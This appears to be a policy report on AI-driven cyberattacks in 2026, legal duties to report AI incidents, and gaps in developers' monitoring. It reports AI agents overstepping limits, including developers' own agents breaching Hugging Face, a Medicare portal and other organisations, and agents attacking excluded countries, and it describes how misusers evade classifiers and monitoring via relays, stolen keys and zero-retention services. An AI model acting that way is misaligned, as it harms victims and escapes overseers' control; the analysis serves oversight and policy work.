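GreyNoise also describes the campaign as "Agents Gone Wild". The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the compromised installations were in those countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) repeats the interpretation that the agents didn't follow their instructions. That may be true, but GreyNoise says it doesn't know why it happened, and Blackpoint's files suggest a more ordinary explanation. The exclusions changed during the campaign, and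 a later note repeated the instruction to exclude Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which account for 16 of the 20 installations. An outdated target list or incorrect location data could have produced the same result.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system designed to work without even that permission prompt. Google had found the system, called exploit_agent, on a staging server exposed to the internet. It was connected to several models, some run by outside providers and some run locally.

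The system continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix. It used the differences to try to work out which flaw the fix had removed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. It needed no human approval to move from reconnaissance to attack, whereas people had approved that move in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

Google describes this as automated vulnerability discovery, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that the system was working on n-days, which are flaws that had already been disclosed. This is therefore weaker evidence that a model can find new flaws than Heelan's discovery in the Linux kernel, though the system still threatens anyone who installs fixes late.

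The server is direct evidence that someone had built the system, connected it to models and pointed it at real software. Google found the system's analysis of access controls in Spectra, a WordPress plugin. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and removing other attackers' back doors, so the operator was probably doing more than experimenting.

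The server's contents don't connect the stolen data to the system's exploits. NDTV notes that Google hasn't established that any particular exploit from exploit_agent led to a theft, and the operator could also have got in with the password-guessing scripts. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a stronger claim to Information Age, calling it the first case her group had identified of an attacker using models to automate the discovery, the exploit and its use "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Google may have unpublished evidence for this, but the public evidence is much stronger on the system's design than on its results.

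The victims also have to be inferred. Data on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* says that Google published neither a verified list of victims nor a count of successful intrusions.

In February, France's national cybersecurity agency wrote that it knew of no AI-aided attacks on French targets, according to Journal de l'économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*. The statement concerned attacks in 2025, so Google's discovery doesn't show that the agency was wrong. But the operators of a site that exploit_agent had attacked might have seen only a break-in through an outdated plugin, with no sign that a model was involved.

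The configuration file contains comments in Russian. One describes the access keys as being for an exploit_agent "pilot". Another is an instruction to the reader to enter the keys in the file himself and not in the chat. This instruction sounds like an AI assistant addressing its user, although a programmer could have left the same note for a colleague. Cybersecurity360 warns that the Russian text isn't reliable proof of where the operator came from. If a model wrote the comments, their language may only reflect the language of the prompts.

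Nobody outside the operation knows how often the exploits worked. Exploits written by models often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security teams had to check them anyway. A system that launches its own exploits can test them on real targets without a person reading each one, so a low success rate may not matter much to its operator. Vanderlee expects the greater reach of such campaigns to make up for any fall in success rates.

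### ARTEX

Most attackers don't need to build such a system themselves. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. An operator enters a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the work among agents that use existing security tools.

The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists two of the cases in the alert. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal data on about 67,000 people, and a compromise of a ConnectWise cloud backup service affected more than 2,250 customer environments.

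News reports disagree about what that last number measures. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA describe it as access to the customers' environments. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication", and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* also refers to attempted sign-ins. An attempt to sign in can fail, so the figure counts targets, some of which may not have been breached.

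ARTEX relies on outside models and can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and several others, so a victim who recognises its traffic still doesn't know which model it was using. The FBI analysed copies that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, which it described as capable, cheap and without observable guardrails when the user framed the work as penetration testing.

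Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible. Check Point could read the databases of ten that their owners had misconfigured. The larger numbers measure how far the software has spread, but some of the owners may be testing their own networks. The ten databases are much better evidence of what attackers do, though operators who misconfigure their systems may not be typical.

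The FBI also says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. That is plausible given how the tool works, but the alert does not compare its cases with beginners using conventional tools. The developer withdrew the original on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

### Does AI explain the rise in exploited flaws?

According to Google's figures, known exploitation of vulnerabilities nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August.

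August accounts for much of the rise in zero-days, and one unusual month is weak evidence of a trend. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the total was about 88, and the other seven months averaged 9.4, only slightly above the 2025 level.

Clubic therefore attributes most of the overall increase to flaws that already had a fix. This fits what exploit_agent and the PaperCut attacker were doing, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Help Net Security reports that disclosures nearly doubled along with exploits. If so, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited hardly changed, and there were more flaws to exploit. AI may also have contributed to the rise in disclosures, since researchers are using it to find and report flaws, as curl's maintainers have seen. Security companies may also have become better at detecting exploitation.

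Investigators could attribute the rise to attackers' use of AI only if they knew how many of the exploits a model helped to write and how many of those attacks would have happened without it. Evidence from victims' systems seldom shows whether a model was involved, and the counts can't show how many attacks would have happened anyway.

### When the attacker is the developer's own agent

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' own agents reached other organisations' systems during testing or internal use, without any customer misusing them. These incidents offer a rare chance to measure detection lag, the time between an event and the responsible developer learning of it.

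| Event | Earliest confirmed notice | Who knew by then | Disclosure | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 9 days from the start, as OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | OpenAI | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 44 to 74 days |
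| Anthropic's models breached three organisations in evaluations dating back to April | 30 July at the latest | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | At most about four months |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). They give only an upper limit on the lag, because Anthropic must have learned of the breaches before it announced them. In a related case, Journal de l'économie reports that Google found during an internal test that its Gemini tool was in a position to attack real companies. The article gives no date and doesn't say that Gemini attacked any of them, so no lag can be calculated.

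Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. As the victim, Hugging Face had an advantage because it could see that something was wrong without knowing the cause. OpenAI ran the agents, but someone had to examine their behaviour to discover the problem.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person 24 working days. Keeping logs makes such an investigation possible afterwards, but a developer needs software that reviews the logs continuously to catch an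 attack while it is under way.

The delay was longer in the Medicare case. Between six and eleven weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and the company then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. If a legal deadline for reporting starts only when the company finds out, it can shorten the second delay but not the first.

These were in some ways the easiest cases a developer could face. The developer knew who was running the agents and what it had asked them to do, so it didn't have to guess whether a stranger was a penetration tester or a thief. No customer contract restricted its access to the records. If an intrusion could still go unnoticed for weeks, the lack of an alert about a customer's agent is weak evidence that the agent did nothing harmful.

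The comparison has limits. Developers built much of their monitoring to catch misuse by customers, so a customer's agent might have triggered an alert that an internal one did not. Three cases are too few to estimate a typical lag, and they include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

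## Legal duties to monitor and report incidents

The European Union, California and New York have laws that set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, though only for developers of the most powerful models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who must report, and what

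The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

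The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, define incidents in identical words. The governor of New York signed S. 8828 on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
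|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| To whom | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
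| What counts | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident": (1) unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; (3) loss of control that causes death or injury; (4) a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test for this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same four |
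| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| When the clock starts | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe it |
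| Confidentiality | Developers redact what other EU law requires; the Code doesn't provide for publishing incident reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |
| Public summary | None in the Code | Yearly and anonymised, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from 1 January 2028 |

Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available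 elsewhere in a similar form. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's test of what attackers could have found without its models.

These definitions leave out much of what developers and users discover after release. The California Legislature wrote in the law's findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's findings are nearly the same. But neither state requires a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its model to report it as an incident. Three of the four triggers require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer, so a sudden improvement in a model's hacking ability would not meet it.

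The EU's list also consists of harms and breaches. However, the Code has a second reporting route that can cover capabilities.

### Three cases against the definitions

The table below illustrates the gap by applying each law to real cases, as if the law had been in force at the time and had covered the model involved.

| Case | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run largely by Claude | Probably reportable within five days | Probably not reportable |
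| A zero-day found by a defender | Not an incident, but could contribute to an updated risk report | Not reportable |
| The Medicare intrusion by OpenAI's agent | Unclear, but reportable within five days if the breach was serious | Not reportable on the known facts |

The Code's five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement leads, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code lists cyberattacks as an example. GTG-1002 achieved a handful of confirmed intrusions, so it seems to fit. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign after detecting it, so its first report would have been due about halfway through the investigation. That report would have had to identify the model, which Anthropic has never done publicly. A developer who lacks some of the required information can record that it is missing and still file on time, according to act legal's *Serious incident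 reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The legal basis for reporting is less certain than the deadline. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether a break-in that causes none of the listed harms qualifies. The Code's reporting rules also don't specify how bad a breach must be to count as serious, or whether the victims have to be in the EU. In draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, this guidance doesn't address general-purpose models.

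GTG-1002 falls short of the state laws' criteria in two ways. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, so a developer could argue that it had meaningful human oversight, although neither law defines "meaningful". The damage would also have to exceed $1 billion. Stolen trade secrets could count towards that total because property includes intangible property, but nobody has published an estimate of the victims' losses.

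Both laws cover "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that the harm itself has to pass the threshold. A series of attacks that each did $900 million in damage might then never require a report, because the threshold applies to a single incident. But a lawyer might argue that a smaller harm also qualifies if the model had posed a foreseeable risk of a much larger one.

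None of the three regimes would have treated Sean Heelan's use of o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel as an incident, because a zero-day found by a defender involves no harm.

The Code's other route is the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One of the Code's examples is a material change in capabilities, for instance through further training or new tools, which doesn't quite fit Heelan's discovery because o3 hadn't changed. A broader example is developments that suggest the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, which could include an outsider finding a capability in an unchanged model.

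One kernel flaw would hardly meet that standard, but a series of such finds might. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for deciding, with no fixed deadline, and then gives the developer five business days to send the confirmed update. A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore learn of a dangerous capability much later than it would learn of a cyberattack that depended on it.

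The agent in the Medicare case was OpenAI's own. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, including during internal use, but it is uncertain how serious the breach was. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice the intrusion and told the Australian government 84 days after it happened. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, a report would have been due between 49 and 79 days after the intrusion. That report would have gone to the AI Office. The Code's incident rules don't require a developer to tell the victim or a government outside the EU.

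The state laws would count the Medicare intrusion as loss of control only if it had caused death or bodily injury. Otherwise, it could be reportable only under the deception trigger, which would require evidence that the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

All of these deadlines depend on detection. As enacted, SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, although an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself.

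### The duty to look

A duty to report incidents once they are discovered works only if the developer looks for them. The Code therefore requires signatories to monitor their models after release and collect information about the models' capabilities, tendencies and effects. It lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people are using a model. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method.

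Developers have to start keeping records early because, according to the Code, the information that leads up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before they learn that anything has happened. They need those records to write the final incident report, which must include a root-cause analysis with the model's relevant outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

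The Code gives outside researchers a stronger position than most voluntary arrangements for reporting flaws do. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to it. That access includes the version with the fewest safety restrictions, which makes it easier to measure what the model can do. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But each signatory sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify how many are adequate.

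The state laws require less, and neither contains a general duty to look for new capabilities in ordinary use. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the government to a capability before it causes any harm, but only if the capability is relevant to a risk from internal use.

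Reports can also come from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no incident has occurred. An engineer in such a role could therefore report evidence of a dangerous capability when the company itself had no duty to report it, provided the evidence gave reasonable cause for concern.

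### What the companies promise

Under both state laws, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The amount of monitoring these penalties secure depends on what companies have written in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

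Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on predefined categories, such as biological weapons and hacking, and don't define a process for detecting new threats. The median score for risk identification overall, which also covers known risks, was 16%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 47%.

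Overall scores, which also cover safeguards and governance, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all those assessed would have scored 54%. Companies had therefore already committed to many of the practices their competitors lacked, which weakens the argument that these practices are impractical.

Stelling and colleagues measured written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score doesn't prove that a company isn't looking. Anthropic, for example, looks for unexpected uses with Clio, whatever its framework commits it to. But if a company never promised to do something, it can stop doing it without breaking its framework.

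The study also found vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to do what it considered appropriate. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. The state laws now require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which should make such weakening easier to spot.

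Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company without such a list will have trouble recognising which of its users' discoveries are new.

### Public incident databases

Since official reports are confidential, outsiders who want to count AI incidents mostly rely on public collections. People submit reports, usually press articles, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those that describe the same event. An entry can therefore contain several accounts of one incident, including critical ones such as the BleepingComputer article on GTG-1002. The database covers only incidents for which someone has submitted a published report.

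The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies more heavily on automation. AI generated both the news summary and the explanation of the label in its entry on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*. The label is "hazard", which means that harm is plausible but hasn't happened, whereas "incident" is used for actual harm. According to the explanation, the launch was labelled a hazard because the press described the model as able to hack well-protected systems and because earlier OpenAI tools had been involved in cyberattacks. The OECD warns that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views.

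Unlike the three legal definitions, the hazard label can apply to a capability that has harmed nobody. But the Astra entry records news coverage of OpenAI's own announcement that it had rated the model's cyber capability as critical, so it isn't an example of discovery. If a less prominent developer released an equally capable model with no rating and little coverage, there might be no entry.

Counts from such databases therefore depend on press attention as well as on the number of incidents. Suppose 200 comparable incidents occur every year. If reporters cover 10% of them one year and 30% the next, a database built from news will add 20 entries the first year and 60 the second. Some events also get far more coverage than others. A famous company's product launch can generate dozens of articles, while a flaw that a researcher quietly reports to a software maintainer may generate none.

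These collections are still useful for finding cases to study. The Code requires signatories to review press reports, social media and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and a developer may first learn of an attack that way. But a rising count of incidents is weak evidence of how fast dangerous capabilities are emerging unless someone has estimated how coverage changed over the same period.

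### What the laws have produced so far

By December 2026 the reporting laws had produced almost no public evidence. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the California Office of Emergency Services' online schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed early. New York's law isn't yet in force, and its first summary will come a year after California's. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* reports that the EU has had a standard form for incident reports since 4 November 2025, but there is no public count of how many developers have used it.

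There has also been little enforcement to assess. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. No authority appears to have announced a penalty for a missed incident report under these rules. This could mean that developers have complied, few events met the definitions, or regulators have found no violations so far. In both states, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones face the financial penalty for failing to do so.

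California's first summary may not reveal much. Because the thresholds are high, it could list no incidents even if several developers discovered dangerous capabilities that year. If it lists one or two, the state will have to describe them without identifying the company, which may be hard when so few companies train models of this size. The law also bars the state from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

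### Should developers report capabilities before anyone is harmed?

The main argument for earlier reports is that they give defenders more time. Anthropic could give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview because it discovered the model's abilities before general release. When a developer discovers such abilities after release, everyone already has access to the model, so defenders have a head start only until attackers notice the same abilities. A law that requires reports only after harm occurs lets that time run out.

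An authority that receives reports from several companies could also see more than any one of them. If three developers each find that their latest models have become unusually good at the same kind of attack, each may treat its result as a curiosity, but the three results together suggest that other developers' models will soon have the ability too. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It describes incident monitoring as a source of evidence for setting and revising "red lines", limits on AI that governments would treat as unacceptable to cross, so that they can respond to new capabilities as well as to harm. Much of the thinking about how to design reporting still starts from harm, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, draws lessons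 from nine safety-critical industries but concentrates on safety and rights incidents that models have caused.

Authorities mostly need capability reports to describe what the model did, how reliably, with what tools and with how much human help. A developer can describe all of this without explaining how it trained the model. Developers may worry that a detailed report might expose trade secrets, such as how they test their models, what they plan to release or which training method improved the model, but authorities mostly don't need that information. The existing exemptions from public records laws could cover capability reports as well. However, if a report stays with one agency, other developers and the makers of vulnerable software can't learn from it. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, but neither state law sets up a way to share them with companies.

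The worry about helping attackers is harder to answer. Even from a report with no technical detail, an attacker can learn that something is possible and which model to try, which can save weeks of failed experiments. A government collection of such reports would also attract spies. People who find software flaws have long handled a similar problem by telling the maker first and the public later, but the maker can usually remove the flaw with an update. An AI developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts, but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For those models, the strongest case is for quickly and privately warning the people who defend the likely targets, and publishing much later or in general terms.

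If the law required developers to report any surprising ability, cautious lawyers would report everything, and the agency would end up as overloaded as curl's maintainers. But the workload could be manageable. If ten developers each filed 200 reports a year and each report took four hours to assess, the agency would need 8,000 hours of work a year, or between four and five full-time staff. It would probably be harder to find people who can judge whether a claimed capability is real than to pay them.

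A narrower reporting trigger would help more than extra staff. The Code already requires developers to update a Model Report when a discovery undermines their reasons for thinking the model's risks are acceptable, which is roughly the right test. A legislature could attach a short deadline to that test and require a few paragraphs instead of a full revision. This would exclude most odd results but cover a model that began completing intrusions its developer had judged beyond its abilities. The test still relies on the developer's own judgment, so a company with a vague original risk assessment would rarely find that anything had contradicted it.

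A duty to report dangerous capabilities could also discourage companies from looking for them, since a developer that runs fewer tests and reads fewer logs has less to disclose. Under the Code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes part of this incentive, but companies still have bad publicity and customers' reactions to fear. Requiring developers to monitor their models, and giving outside evaluators access to the same models, weakens the incentive more, because a company that hasn't looked risks having somebody else publish the discovery first. If California and New York extended their reporting rules to capabilities, they would need to add a duty to monitor, because neither state currently requires developers to search for dangerous capabilities after release.

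## What these channels miss

Even a developer that monitors its models carefully will miss some misuse. It may have no record of what a user did, or a record that points to the wrong person or covers only part of the activity. Even with a complete record, it may be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

| Cause | Example | What the developer has | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | Someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer | Nothing | Victims and outside investigators |
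| Little data | A customer has zero data retention | Classifier results, but no text to reread | The customer |
| Wrong person | A reseller relay or a stolen key | Conversations under someone else's name | The owner of the key |
| Part of the work | An attacker uses several models in turn | One stage of the operation | The other providers |
| Legitimate appearance | Research with medical and military uses | Everything except the purpose | Colleagues, funders and governments |

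### Missing data

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer receives none of their prompts. Some attackers combine such models with commercial ones. OpenAI reported that the Chinese law enforcement user whose request ChatGPT refused had also described operations that used locally run models. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who built electronic-warfare software with Claude and connected it to a model on an internal network. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude, so banning its accounts couldn't end its simulation work.

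One advantage of open-weight models for studying capabilities is that outside researchers can download the same model and rerun a task, which they can't do with a commercial model that its developer has changed or withdrawn.

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI leaves this content out of the logs it uses to monitor abuse. Classifiers can still score each exchange as it happens, but the provider can no longer compare the content of exchanges over time.

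That loss can be large. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an attacker makes ten requests, each of which attackers are three times as likely to make as other users. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about three in a million. After all ten, it is about 6% if the requests are independent evidence, which would justify a closer look. Real requests aren't fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

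When investigators learn of a new kind of misuse, they also can't search for earlier cases in conversations that weren't stored. This matters particularly for unexpected capabilities, since nobody knows in advance which conversations will be important.

### Misleading and partial records

A stolen key hides the thief behind the owner's name and gives him free computing and something to sell. In one of Anthropic's cases, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner may first notice the theft from the bill, which doesn't show what the thief did with the model. In thefts that Google's Mandiant investigated, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, Help Net Security reports.

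Reseller relays pass many customers' requests to a model through their own accounts, so one account may serve a dozen people, or one organisation may use thousands of accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like light use.

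Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic believes that one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. A developer's logs can therefore contain misuse by people who never chose its model, so they are weak evidence of which models such people prefer.

When an operation uses several models, each provider may see only activity that looks ordinary. In a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages over two weeks, posing as invented people. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers who posed as ordinary users, and a third model produced profile pictures. Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange with Claude.

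Dividing work among different companies' models hides what the models can do together, since each company could correctly report that its own model did only a modest part.

Even when one provider has all the conversations, each request can look routine. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to look up suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents for goods with civilian and military uses. Anthropic detected an effort to evade European trade controls, partly because the manager's briefings to a director described it openly. Misuse of biological research is harder to detect, because even the full context may leave the purpose unclear.

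### Five biological cases

Anthropic's report describes five cases of research that could help someone develop biological weapons. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic says it isn't claiming that they intended harm. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests about the grant application | Later, help with editing research documents |
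| Avian influenza | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Help with data analysis, study design and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Allowed the request | A complete draft of a grant application |
| Venom peptides | Mostly allowed the work, by design | Help with a collection of toxins and a system for optimising them |
| Other toxins | Mostly allowed the work, by design | Help with computational redesign and progress reports |

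The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, on how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute.

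The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because of the subject and the institution. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content.

The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through accounts outside that service. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how it learned about the platform, but those accounts probably supplied much of the evidence. The developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see that the fallback existed, but its logs couldn't show the other model's answers.

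Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept accessing Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. The classifier had stopped Claude from helping with the original application, but the chikungunya research still continued.

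In the avian influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited uplift, much less than a more capable model would have, and mainly in the form of "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

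Study design isn't usually clerical work, and the researcher also used Claude to interpret and prioritise experiments. The estimate may still be right, since Anthropic examined the exchanges in detail and says these two models can't perform expert-level biology. But Anthropic reports no comparison with a similar scientist working without Claude, so the estimate is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

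The orthopoxvirus application came through a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The research aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that ability, but the classifier allowed the request because of its dual uses and stated aim.

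An hour is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the applicant would have needed alone or whether experts judged the plan sound. The case is good evidence that Opus 5 can produce a complete research proposal, but weaker evidence that the proposal would work or that the applicant couldn't have written it without help.

The classifier mostly allowed the two toxin projects because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were designing new compounds, largely with therapeutic aims, although some of the compounds could also be harmful. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That is a reason for suspicion, but scientists also do this to protect unpublished work.

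Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country wouldn't have broken that rule, so Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself was acceptable.

### What the biological cases support

Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, often knowing that their work has dual uses. It doesn't consider them evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

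The headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates the cases. According to the article, Anthropic withheld details partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims. "Blocked" also fits some cases much better than others, since Claude gave substantial help in several before Anthropic banned the accounts.

Anthropic argues from these cases for keeping some data, checking who its customers are, and offering its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes. The chikungunya platform is the best argument for keeping data, because its users' conversations passed through a service that kept none. More data would have helped much less with the toxin projects, because Anthropic could already read many of those conversations and still couldn't establish what the research was for. Those projects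 are better evidence for checking customers.

### The case against keeping more data

Anthropic had already acted on the argument for retention. From 9 June 2026, it kept prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its other Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, including for business customers that had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access.

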